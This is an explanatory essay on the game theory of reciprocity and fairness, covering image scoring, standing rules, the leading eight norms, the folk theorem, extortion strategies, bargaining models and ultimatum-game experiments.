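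Alexander described two ways help might come back to the helper. In the first, Anna helps Ben, Ben helps Carl and Carl helps Anna. Boyd and Richerson modelled such circles in 1989 and found them fragile, because one person who fails to pass the help on breaks the chain. In the second, Anna helps Ben, and Carl sees this and later helps Anna. Laboratory evidence supports the second. People with a record of helping usually get more help from third parties, and people are often more than twice as willing to help when they know others will hear about their decision. These findings fit Alexander's view that much apparent altruism is an investment in reputation, though the helpers may not see it that way.

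### Two rules and a simple score

A model of indirect reciprocity needs an *action rule*, which prescribes whom to help, and an *assessment rule*, which determines what others think of a person afterwards. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) defines a social norm as this pair of rules.

Most models put these rules into a game simpler than the farmers' Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can give up *c* to provide the recipient with a larger benefit *b*, or can refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. The donor decides by applying the action rule to the recipient's reputation. Observers then use the assessment rule to judge what the donor did, and the donor carries the resulting reputation into later rounds, when the donor may need help. The same two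 people may never meet again, so tit for tat would not work here.

The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest assessment rule, *image scoring*, in 1998. People gain a point when they help and lose one when they refuse. In a simplified version, people have a good reputation if they helped on the last occasion and a bad one if they refused. A "discriminator" helps only people with good reputations.

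Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, works out how well people must know one another for reputation to sustain cooperation. Suppose a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability *q* and gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. Someone who refuses to help saves the effort *c*, but later misses out on the benefit *b* whenever the next potential helper has heard about the refusal. So cooperation can survive only if *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. If helping takes Anna one hour and saves the other person five, more than one donor in five must know the recipient's reputation. People must also interact often enough. If half the donors know the recipient's reputation, people who help everyone except known refusers can hold out against people who never help only if each person expects more than about 2.3 rounds.

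Suppose Ben cheated Carl last year. This year Ben asks Anna for help, and Anna, who knows what he did, refuses, as the action rule requires. But image scoring counts every refusal against the person who refuses, so Anna loses her good name. When she needs help herself, Dora, who saw her turn Ben away, refuses to help her, so Anna would have done better to help Ben.

If enough people draw that conclusion, nobody penalises cheats any more. This happens repeatedly in Sigmund's simulated populations. As with tit for tat, people who help everyone become common by chance, and cheats multiply by exploiting them. Once few indiscriminate helpers are left, the discriminators recover and drive out the cheats.

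Innocent mistakes do similar damage. Suppose that everyone in the valley is a discriminator and that observers misjudge 1 percent of actions. A donor who meets a good person helps and becomes good, while one who meets a bad person refuses and becomes bad. Donors therefore take on the reputation of whomever they meet, except when observers make mistakes, which turn good into bad and bad into good at the same rate. In the long run, half the valley has a bad reputation and half of all requests for help are refused.

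### Justified defection

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule in 1986. In his model, one member of a group needs help in each round, and all the others can contribute. Everybody starts in *good standing* and loses it only by refusing to help a needy member who is also in good standing. The rule is to help members in good standing and refuse the others. Sugden thought a group could run a kind of mutual insurance this way, and he applied the same idea to two players in contrite tit for tat.

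Under Sugden's rule, Ben lost his standing when he cheated Carl, so Anna keeps hers when she refuses to help him. Her refusal is a *justified defection*. If Carl refuses to help Ben, he is retaliating in the ordinary sense, and he also keeps his standing.

This is where retaliation first differs from wrongdoing. In tit for tat, Ben's original refusal and Carl's answer to it are the same move, and image scoring deducts a point for each. Carl may be just as angry as Ben was, and his refusal may do just as much damage. But Carl refused a cheat, whereas Ben refused an honest man, so observers can tell the two refusals apart only if they consider whom each man refused and what that person had done before.

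"Justified" here means only that the group doesn't count the refusal against the person who refused. If a village held a man in bad standing for staying out of a feud, refusing to help him bring in his harvest would be justified in this sense, even if the crop rotted.

The rule also prevents bad standing from spreading. A donor now earns good standing either by helping someone in good standing or by refusing someone in bad standing, so with the same 1 percent of misjudgements, about 99 percent of the valley is in good standing at any time.

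The table shows how observers judge a donor under four assessment rules. The rules give the same judgments when the donor meets a good person, but differ when the donor, like Anna, meets a bad one.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
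| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Under shunning, Anna loses her good reputation whatever she does, because she came into contact with Ben. Under simple standing, she keeps it whether she helps him or refuses, and under stern judging, she keeps it only if she refuses.

Observers need more information to apply any rule that excuses Anna than to apply image scoring. To judge her, Dora has to know Ben's standing. Ben's standing depends on whether Carl was in good standing when Ben refused him, which depends on Carl's own past dealings. Sigmund doubts that people normally have this much information, or could keep track of it if they did. People do gossip, however, and he quotes a remark that direct reciprocity needs a face and indirect reciprocity needs a name.

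### The leading eight

In 2004 the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked every rule of this kind. Observers could consider the donor's action, the donor's existing reputation and the recipient's reputation, which makes eight possible situations and therefore 256 assessment rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa combined each with 16 action rules, which gave 4,096 systems. Only eight of these, which researchers call the leading eight, kept cooperation high and also resisted invasion by people who acted differently.

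Glynatsi and colleagues list what the eight rules have in common. Good people help each other and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse a bad one and stay good, as in Anna's case. A bad person who helps a good one becomes good again. The rules differ only in how they judge a good person who helps a bad one, and a bad person who either helps or refuses another bad one. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, while image scoring and shunning are not. So in this model every rule that sustains cooperation reliably includes justified defection.

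For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues show that the long-run value of a good reputation is exactly *b*, the benefit of being helped, because a person keeps a reputation until they next act as a donor and on average needs help once before then. If observers misjudge a fraction *μ* of actions, helping a good person raises the chance of a good reputation from *μ* to 1 − *μ*. Helping is therefore worthwhile when (1 − 2*μ*)*b* is greater than the cost, *c*. If one judgement in ten is wrong, the benefit must be more than 1.25 times the cost. This threshold rises to about 1.54 if, in addition, one in ten intended acts of help fails and observers mistake one refusal in ten for help.

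Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tried to explain why some systems work and others fail. They let observers consider what the other player did as well, which gave 1,048,576 systems to test. The games included Prisoner's Dilemmas; snowdrift games, in which the best reply to someone who refuses is to help; and stag hunts, in which each player does best by matching the other.

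They found that the most stable cooperative systems all have a *consistent* assessment rule, which judges people good if and only if they act as the system's own action rule prescribes. Simple standing is not consistent. Its action rule has Anna refuse Ben, but she stays in good standing even if she helps him, so observers can't distinguish her from someone who helps everybody. In stag hunts, such indiscriminate helpers can spread. Stern judging is consistent, but it fails in some snowdrift games, where two people in bad standing do better by helping each other and stern judging condemns them for it.

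Only one of the leading eight, consistent standing, is stable in every game Peña and colleagues considered. Under this rule, people in bad standing make amends by helping the next person they meet, whether that person's standing is good or bad. The proof assumes that misjudgements are extremely rare, that people always act as they intend, and that everyone holds the same opinion of each person.

### When people disagree about Ben

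That last assumption matters. Suppose Dora has heard that Ben cheated Carl, but her neighbour Eli hasn't. When Anna refuses to help Ben, Dora thinks she is justified, while Eli thinks she has let down an honest man. They now disagree about Anna as well as Ben. If Dora later helps Anna, or Eli refuses to, others have a reason to disagree about Dora and Eli too. According to *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, in models where opinions are private, more and more behaviour usually comes to look unjustified to somebody, reputations decay, and cooperation eventually collapses.

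The damage from such disagreements depends on the assessment rule. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) consider what happens when a donor, Anna, helps Ben, whom the observers Dora and Eli disagree about. Under simple standing, both think well of Anna, and the disagreement stops there. Under stern judging, Eli approves of her and Dora condemns her. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's calculations, people who use stern judging help each other no more than half the time, and people who never help can always invade.

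The four rules that are lenient about helping the bad, including simple standing, do much better, with nearly complete cooperation when mistakes are rare. But they are stable only within limits. If people never fail to act as they intended and rarely misjudge others, the benefit of help must be less than twice its cost, because above that ratio people who help everyone do better than those who discriminate. Consistent standing produces an intermediate level of cooperation, with people helping each other about 80 percent of the time, and it resists invasion over a wider range than the lenient rules do.

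So the two bodies of work favour different rules for the same reason. Condemning people who help the guilty keeps indiscriminate helpers in check when everyone agrees on who is guilty, but it spreads the quarrel when people disagree.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable in the extreme case where people's opinions are statistically independent. Anna then can't infer Eli's opinion of Ben from her own, so she can't predict whether Eli will think her refusal to help Ben justified. To Eli, she seems to help at random some fraction of the time, so her reputation depends only on how often she helps. She does best by helping everybody if a good reputation is worth the effort, and nobody otherwise. She has nothing to gain by treating Ben differently from anyone else, and the distinction between justified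 and unjustified refusals no longer affects what anyone does.

Murase and Hilbe measure agreement as the probability that one person thinks well of someone, given that another person does. Gossip and seeing the same events both raise this probability, and cooperation becomes easier to sustain as it rises.

Cooperation is also much harder to maintain if donors sometimes can't find out a recipient's reputation, because cheats are harder to spot, according to *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025). Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, study Judging, one of the strictest of the leading eight norms. When opinions are private, Judging divides a population into hostile camps, and cooperation is lower than under any of the other seven. Yet it offers the best protection if some people are much more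 prone to misjudging others, because those people end up with bad reputations themselves. Whether that counts in its favour depends on whether careless judges deserve to lose help, which can't be settled with the model.

Disagreement can also follow group lines, so a person may have a good name in one group and a bad one in another. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* models overlapping groups and finds that cooperation within a small local group is more likely to last than cooperation across the whole society, even when society-wide cooperation would benefit people more. Similarly, Efferson and colleagues found in Papua New Guinea that people dealt more generously with members of their own group.

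### How people judge a refusal

All these models assume an assessment rule and work out its consequences. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked which rule people use. Each participant read one of 18 versions of a story in which a donor either helped or refused to help a recipient, and then rated the donor. The versions varied the donor's choice and whether the donor and the recipient each had a good reputation, a bad one or none.

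Helping raised the donor's reputation by one step, whoever received the help. Refusing lowered it by one step, unless the recipient had a bad reputation, in which case it did not change. So participants excused Anna for refusing Ben but gave her no credit for it, and her reputation stayed good if it was already good, or neutral if they knew nothing about her.

Participants also approved of helping people with bad reputations, which fits simple standing but not stern judging. Their judgements are closer to the lenient rules, which cope best with disagreement, than to the consistent rules that Peña and colleagues found most stable when everyone agrees. This may be because people are used to not knowing what others think, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The participants were also judging short written stories that presented reputations as facts.

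### How widespread the norm is

The broadest evidence concerns returning favours rather than refusing to cooperate with cheats. In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), Gouldner proposed that the moral codes of all societies contain two minimal demands, that people should help those who have helped them and should not injure those who have helped them. He thought this norm was as universal as the incest taboo, but he presented this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

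In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages in which people morally evaluated any of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including reciprocating. Of the 962 evaluations they found, 961 were positive. The one exception concerned property, not the return of favours. On the Pacific islands of Chuuk, people could admire open theft as a display of dominance. Most of the seven kinds of behaviour appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

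In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven kinds and used software to search for them in ethnographic accounts of 196 further societies. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living.

These studies make it even harder to imagine a society that is indifferent to ingratitude. However, they rely on what ethnographers chose to write down, so a norm may be missing from the record only because nobody asked about it. They also measure whether people praise a kind of behaviour, not how often they practise it. The evidence on justified defection is thinner and, as Glynatsi and colleagues note, somewhat mixed.

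Gouldner also observed that the norm of reciprocity doesn't fix what people must give back, or how much, so it can fit very different social arrangements. A tenant who owes his landlord loyalty for a poor plot of land can say he is returning a favour, and so can two neighbours who trade equal days of work.

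## Why repeated interaction does not guarantee fair terms

The tenant who owes loyalty for a poor plot and the neighbours who trade equal days of work both follow a norm of returning favours. Their arrangements can also last without an outside enforcer, because each party would do worse by breaking off. According to a general result in game theory, a great many arrangements can last in this way, including unfair ones.

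### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, two players who are patient enough and expect to keep meeting can sustain, as a Nash equilibrium, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. The theorem got its name because several game theorists reached it independently in the early 1950s (Binmore, *The Origins of Fair Play*, 2007). The payoff a player can secure alone is the most they can get when the other player tries to keep that payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst the other player can do to you is refuse to help every time. Your best response is to refuse as well, which gives you a payoff of 1.

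To prove this, suppose the players settle on a pattern of moves that produces the outcome in question. Each follows the pattern as long as the other does, and after any departure holds the other to the lowest payoff they can impose, forever. Someone who departs may gain for one round but does worse afterwards, and the later loss outweighs the gain if *w* is high enough. The grim trigger calculation for steady help is a special case of this argument, which works just as well for other patterns.

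The players must also be able to see what the other does, which Binmore thinks people in small bands of hunter-gatherers could do easily. Real punishments are usually milder than the one in the proof, although diamond traders in Antwerp permanently exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. Among people who live together, Binmore expects others to greet an offender less warmly or turn away from them, because the next offender may be a friend or oneself.

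### A stable bargain on unequal terms

Suppose Adam and Eve, two more of the valley's farmers, have the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Eve helps Adam every year. Adam helps her for two years, refuses in the third, and then repeats the cycle. Both know that if either departs from this pattern, neither will ever help again. Over each cycle, Adam gets 3, 3 and 5, an average of 3.67, while Eve gets 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2. Both averages are higher than the 1 that each could secure alone.

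With *w* at 0.9, neither Adam nor Eve gains by breaking off the arrangement. Eve's best time to do so is the year before one of Adam's refusals, while he is still helping. She would get 5 that year and 1 a year afterwards, which is worth 14, while carrying on is worth about 20. In the year he refuses, she could refuse too and get 1 instead of 0, but 1 a year from then on is worth only 10, while carrying on is worth about 19. For Adam, breaking off is worth 14 and carrying on is worth about 36.

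| Adam refuses | Adam's average | Eve's average | Lowest *w* at which neither gains by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Every third year | 3.67 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Every second year | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Two years in three | 4.33 | 1 | None |

The worse Eve's terms are, the longer she must expect the relationship to last for them to be worth accepting. But if *w* is 0.9, Adam could refuse her every second year and the terms would still be worth accepting.

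Ruling out wasteful arrangements would not leave only the equal one, because Eve's bad bargain is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no other arrangement gives either player more without giving the other less. Binmore points out that, more generally, repeated games usually have many efficient equilibria.

Suppose Eve refuses to help one year until she gets equal terms. Under the existing terms, she has broken the bargain, and Adam is retaliating when he withdraws his help. If the neighbours also judge by those terms, they will think his refusal justified. Reciprocity enforces the terms but doesn't determine what they are. Her strike would leave her worse off by an average of 1 a year and him by 2.67, so he might well give in, but he might also be able to wait longer than she can. The folk theorem doesn't determine which will happen, since both the old terms and equal ones are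 equilibria.

Large populations in Nowak's simulations evolved to the highest possible payoff, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because he measured the average over a single population in which anyone might end up on either side of a bargain. In many of his snowdrift games, players who remembered only one round settled on rules under which one partner kept helping and the other kept refusing for long stretches, a result that resembles Eve's position. Taking turns would have given a higher average payoff, but a rule for taking turns could not spread once the population had settled.

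### How punishment can stabilise any norm

A whole group can sustain a norm much as Adam and Eve sustain their bargain. Suppose a village expects every family to spend ten days a year on some task, and each of thirty neighbours will withhold half a day's help from a family that doesn't. A family that shirks saves ten days of work but loses fifteen days of help, so it does better to comply, whether the task is building a dam that protects everyone's fields or a wall that nobody needs. This is the reasoning behind Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can stabilise potentially any norm.

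Punishing people takes effort, so a group needs members who are willing to do it. In a model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1992, people punish both those who break the norm and those who fail to punish. Once nearly everyone complies, little punishment is needed, so maintaining the threat takes almost no effort.

A norm can persist even when people no longer want to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses practices such as footbinding and female genital cutting, which groups may continue because each wrongly believes that the others are committed to them. A group that admitted its doubts alone would risk its standing, so change may require all the groups to publicly reveal their real preferences at the same time.

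Punishment upholds equality just as readily. Binmore reports that anthropologists broadly agree that hunter-gatherer societies surviving into the twentieth century had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, on markedly equal terms. People hoarded food when they thought they could get away with it, and shared mostly because others would punish them if they didn't. In some of these societies, one person could take food from another who she thought had more than his share, and if the rest of the group agreed, he could not resist.

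### Extortion

Adam and Eve's bargain required both to know the pattern. But Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can impose unequal terms without any agreement.

Suppose Adam decides each year's move by chance, with odds that depend on the previous year. If both helped, he helps again with probability 11/13. If he helped and Eve refused, the probability is 1/2. If he refused and she helped, it is 7/26, and if both refused, he refuses again. In a long game, whatever Eve does,

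Adam's average − 1 = 3 × (Eve's average − 1).

If Eve always refuses, both get 1. If she always helps, Adam refuses her in four years out of eleven, and he averages 3.73 while she averages 1.91. For every extra point she earns, he earns three more, and she earns the most by helping him every year. The result is close to the bargain in which Adam refuses every third year, but this time Eve arrives at it just by trying to earn as much as she can.

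The general formula replaces 3 with any number above 1. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) write this number as χ in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, and ask whether extortionate strategies would spread. In a single large population they don't, because a successful strategy soon meets copies of itself, and two extortioners hold each other to a payoff of 1. Extortioners can help break up a population of constant defectors, but more cooperative strategies then replace them.

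In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied generous strategies, the opposite of extortion. An extortioner takes the larger part of any gain above mutual defection, while a generous player bears the larger part of any shortfall below mutual cooperation. Their simulated populations moved from extortion to generosity and spent over a hundred times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Two generous players get 3 each, so evolution did produce equal terms in these populations.

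That reassurance depends on everyone belonging to one population. Hilbe and colleagues also considered two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers or rulers and subjects. An extortionate ruler never has to play another ruler, so extortion can benefit rulers however common it becomes. But once the subjects help unconditionally, rulers do even better by never helping, and the arrangement breaks down. Extortion therefore lasts only if the extorting side is slow to change. In a simulation of host animals and the microbes living inside them, where the microbes adapted faster, the hosts received more than 90 percent of the surplus on average.

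A person who sees what Adam is doing can also refuse to go along. Press and Dyson noted that the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If Eve refuses, she gives up 0.91 a year and Adam loses 2.73. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies that exploit this difference, so that an extortioner who adjusts to earn more ends up offering an even split. Refusing may work less well if the player who earns more also wins a prize, the situation studied in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019).

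People don't always hold out against unfair terms. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which subjects played against computer programs. When the games were long and the subjects knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. After some learning, subjects cooperated about equally with both kinds. Perhaps they saw no point in punishing a program, in which case the finding may not carry over to a human opponent such as a landlord.

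### Repeated ultimatum games

Two 2026 models by the same three physicists study repeated bargaining directly. In one, *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026), an offerer proposes either half of a sum or a small share, while an accepter simultaneously demands one of those two amounts. They reach a deal unless the offer is below the demand. Each player can either stick to one choice or respond to the other's last move.

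When selection was strong, fairness became less common as the expected number of rounds rose. Suppose the small share is 5 percent and the accepter plays the equivalent of tit for tat, first demanding half and then copying the last offer. Someone who always offers 5 percent gets nothing in the first round, but the accepter then demands only 5 percent, so the offerer keeps 95 percent in every later round. Someone who always offers half keeps 50 percent every round. If *w* is the probability of another round, the low offerer earns more overall when 95*w* exceeds 50, which means *w* above about 0.53, or slightly more than two expected rounds. Tit for tat fails to protect fairness here because copying a low offer rewards the person who made it, whereas copying a refusal in the Prisoner's Dilemma hurts the person who refused.

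An accepter who demands half every time is much harder to exploit. Mandal and colleagues found that a population of such accepters, paired with offerers who offer what the accepter last demanded, resists offerers who always offer little and accepters who always settle for little, however long the game. But it does not resist every kind of unfair newcomer. A population in which all offerers offer little and all accepters settle for it is also stable, since no offerer has a reason to give more.

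The second model, from *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026), gives the offerer a renewable resource, such as a fishing ground, which the accepter helps to harvest. Each deal depletes the resource, and each failed deal lets it recover. If the resource grows back quickly, fair division usually prevails. If it grows back slowly, low offers and high demands become common once the resource runs down. Deals then fail, the resource recovers, and fair division returns. A rejection that looks spiteful can therefore help restore fair terms, even if neither party intends it. But this works only because the fishing ground recovers when a deal fails, whereas a landlord and tenant who cannot agree at harvest time lose the crop.

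### Fairness as a way of choosing among equilibria

Binmore accepts that reciprocity does not determine the terms, and argues that this is why people have a sense of fairness. Drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use, and almost any rule is better than none. People who share food likewise need a rule about who gets how much. A leader could choose the rule, but Binmore thinks our foraging ancestors had no leaders, so fairness evolved as the way to settle on one equilibrium.

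Binmore's account starts from food-sharing. Two foragers who agree to share don't know who will come home empty-handed, so each wants terms that would be tolerable for the unlucky one. Binmore suggests that people later extended this habit from imagining themselves unlucky to imagining themselves as the other person. The result resembles the philosopher John Rawls's *original position*, an imagined situation in which people choose social rules without knowing what place they will have in society.

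Imagining being someone else requires a way to weigh that person's gains against one's own. Binmore thinks culture supplies the weights, mostly because people copy those they admire. With no outside enforcer, he argues, people will regard a division as fair if each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to their weight. If Adam and Eve have equal weights, each should gain 2 over mutual refusal, which they do by always helping each other. But if Adam's weight in the valley is twice Eve's, the same principle counts it as fair for him to refuse her every fourth year, so that he averages 3.5 and she averages 2.25.

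Binmore expects those weights to reflect who holds power. In his view, fairness is a way of balancing power and never replaced it. He adds that urging the abolition of slavery would have been pointless in classical times, when even Aristotle thought some people were natural slaves. He may be right about what reformers could have achieved, but that doesn't answer the slave, whose complaint was about the weights themselves. Binmore doesn't claim to answer that complaint. He says that he, like everyone else, has no moral authority, only aspirations for a better society.

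Robert Sugden, whose rules of standing and contrition anticipated later work on reciprocity, replied in the same publication. He agrees with Binmore that morality evolved, but doubts that anybody settles everyday conflicts by simulating a bargain in the original position. For example, when two cars approach a crossroads, the driver who arrives first goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects others to, and he resents drivers who break it because they harm him. He thinks the rule spread because it is easy to learn and to apply to new situations. In his view, Binmore has replaced moral absolutes with ideal rationality.

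Binmore answered that he too believes norms usually evolve gradually. He rejects only the claim that there is nothing special about fairness norms, and he concedes that his method is speculative. His theory predicts that in every well-established society, judgements of fairness should respond in the same way to need, effort, ability and status, even though the amounts differ. This prediction could distinguish the two views.

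Some of Binmore's evidence fits Sugden's view at least as well as it fits Binmore's. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore describes an experiment by the anthropologist Jean Ensminger among the Orma of East Africa, who contributed generously to a common fund. Her assistants immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting for projects such as schools, which villagers enforce strictly. The players seem to have carried a familiar rule into a new setting, which is how Sugden thinks conventions spread.

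Sugden's account helps Eve no more than Binmore's does. If people come to see a breach of any established convention as unfair, Adam can sincerely feel cheated when Eve refuses to help him in the year when it is her turn to go without.

### Equal shares, and unequal shares between groups

The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether equal division would evolve without any special sense of fairness. In his version of a bargaining game, pairs of people meet at random and each claims a third, a half or two thirds of a cake. If the claims add up to no more than the whole cake, each gets what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. Claims that earn more become more common.

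The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population in which, at the start, a sixth of the members claim a third of what is being divided, a third of them claim half, and half of them claim two thirds. The modest members earn 1/3 on average, those who claim half earn 1/4, and the greedy earn 1/9, because they get something only when they meet someone modest. The greedy group shrinks, and once it is less than a third of the population, claiming half earns more than claiming a third. Eventually everybody claims half. Most of 200 randomly chosen starting populations ended the same way, and all did when people were somewhat more likely than chance to meet others who made the same claim.

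The runs that don't reach equal division end in a population that is half modest and half greedy. Everyone there averages a third of a cake, and a person who claimed half would average only a quarter. Equal division is the most likely result but not certain, and it usually emerges because it avoids clashes, not because anyone cares about equality.

An equal split loses most of its advantage over unequal ones when people can tell each other apart. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) considers populations divided into visible groups, whose members learn to make one claim against their own group and another against outsiders. Suppose two people each claim a share of a cake, and both get nothing if their claims exceed the whole. If Reds mostly claim two thirds when they meet Blues, a Blue who claims half usually gets nothing, so Blues learn to claim a third and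 Reds keep claiming two thirds. These claims add up to the whole cake, so nobody has a reason to change. Within a single population, by contrast, people who claim two thirds often meet each other and get nothing. The group labels can be as arbitrary as the choice of which side of the road to drive on, but they can leave one group worse off for life.

Skyrms found a milder version of the same effect. People who press their claims on their own territory and give way on other people's avoid fights, and the habit works as a primitive form of property. Since each person is sometimes at home and sometimes away, no one always has the advantage, as can happen when it depends on a fixed label such as Blue.

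A group's size can affect the terms it gets. If Blues are a tenth of the population and people meet at random, nine out of ten people a Blue meets are Red, while Reds seldom meet Blues. Blues therefore learn to deal with Reds faster than Reds learn to deal with Blues. When claiming little is the safer choice at first, Blues settle into it before Reds have adjusted. Reds here resemble the slow-changing hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation, though in other conditions faster learning can help the minority. A group may also get better terms because it loses less when a deal fails, which philosophers call a threat advantage, but O'Connor's mechanism works without one.

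### Leaving for a better partner

So far Eve has had to choose between Adam's terms and no help at all. In practice she may be able to find another partner. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that this freedom explains fair sharing better than tit for tat does.

Suppose Greta harvests 8 sacks alone and Hugo harvests 4, but together they harvest 18. Any division that gives Greta more than 8 sacks and Hugo more than 4 leaves both better off than working alone. By the folk theorem, repeated interaction can sustain any of these divisions, from just over 8 sacks for Greta to just under 14.

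If both of them can look for other partners, Greta could team up with someone as strong as she is. They would bring in 24 sacks and get 12 each, since their alternatives are equally good, so she won't accept less than 12 from Hugo. Hugo could join somebody of his own strength and get 6, so he won't accept less than 6 from her. Greta and Hugo bring in 18 sacks together, so the only split both will accept is 12 for her and 6 for him, which is exactly in proportion to what each could bring in alone. They reach this split without punishing each other, because a greedy partner ends up working alone and an overgenerous one attracts people who take advantage.

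Eve's case changes in the same way if somebody else in the valley will help her every year in return for equal help. When *w* is 0.9, a fresh start with that person is worth 30 to her, while staying with Adam is worth about 21 at the start of his three-year cycle. She should therefore leave unless she would lose at least about 9, or three good harvests, in finding the new partner.

A later theory by André and colleagues extends the idea to moral judgement in general. As Le Pargneux describes it in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), people work out which mutual obligations would benefit everyone most if all kept them, and judge it wrong to break those obligations. This would explain why people often judge as if they had agreed to a contract, even when no contract exists.

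Of the proposals so far, partner choice gives the most definite answer to the question the folk theorem leaves open, because it derives particular shares. Hunter-gatherers pose a problem for it, since a good hunter doesn't usually keep meat in proportion to his skill. A defender can reply, much as Binmore suggests, that a hunter who gives meat away today insures himself against failed hunts later. This reply works if even good hunters often come home with nothing, but it works less well for a hunter who can expect always to give more than he receives.

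Proportional sharing also depends on people being able to get better terms elsewhere. If Hugo is new to the valley and nobody except Greta will work with him, she can offer him slightly over 4 sacks and keep nearly 14. If he is a Blue and all the other landowners are Reds who claim two thirds, he can leave any of them, but the next will offer the same terms.

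## What experiments show about retaliation and fairness

Someone who rejects bad terms gives up whatever those terms offered. This can benefit people who will deal with each other again, but many people reject bad terms even from a stranger they will never meet again. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, say $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The two usually play anonymously and only once.

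In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) report in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that across hundreds of experiments most proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent, and responders refused offers below 20 percent about half the time. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, and proposers who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. Raising the stakes changes little, and Fehr and Gächter cite a study in which the sum equalled three months of the subjects' income. The pattern holds in many countries, though the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon rarely refuse a low offer.

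Fear of refusal explains much of the generosity of proposers in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, where the other player has to accept whatever she is given, people give away only 10 to 25 percent on average, and the most common choices are to give nothing or to give half. It is harder to explain why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game.

Responders who refuse usually say the offer was unfair, which could mean two things. Eve may dislike getting 2 while Adam gets 8, however that came about. Economists call this inequity aversion. Or she may resent Adam for choosing to give her 2 and refuse in order to hurt him, which is retaliation.

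### Two models of a refusal

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt turned inequity aversion into a formula in 1999. For two players it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0),

where x is my money, y is the other player's and U is how much I value the outcome. The weight α measures how much I mind being behind, and β how much I mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than α. With more players, I compare myself with each of the others and average the results.

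If Eve accepts 2 out of 10, she is 6 behind, so the outcome is worth 2 − 6α to her. If she refuses, both get nothing and the outcome is worth 0, so she refuses if α is greater than 1/3. People refuse an offer of 1 if their α is above 1/8, an offer of 3 if it is above 3/4, and an offer of 4 only if it is above 2. Refusals become rarer as offers rise, as we would expect if α varies from person to person.

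The other weight, β, determines how much a dictator gives. A dictator who hands over a dollar loses one dollar but narrows the gap by two, so he gains from giving if β is above 1/2, and he keeps giving until the shares are equal. This prediction fits the two most common gifts, nothing and half, but not the gifts in between.

The formula also can't explain why responders in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. An offer of 8 would put Eve 6 ahead, and even if β were 1 the deal would still be worth 8 − 6 = 2 to her, so the formula predicts that she would accept. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* suggests that these responders disliked inequality even in their own favour, or didn't want to owe a debt they would find hard to repay. If they refused to avoid the debt, they did so because they took the duty to return a gift seriously.

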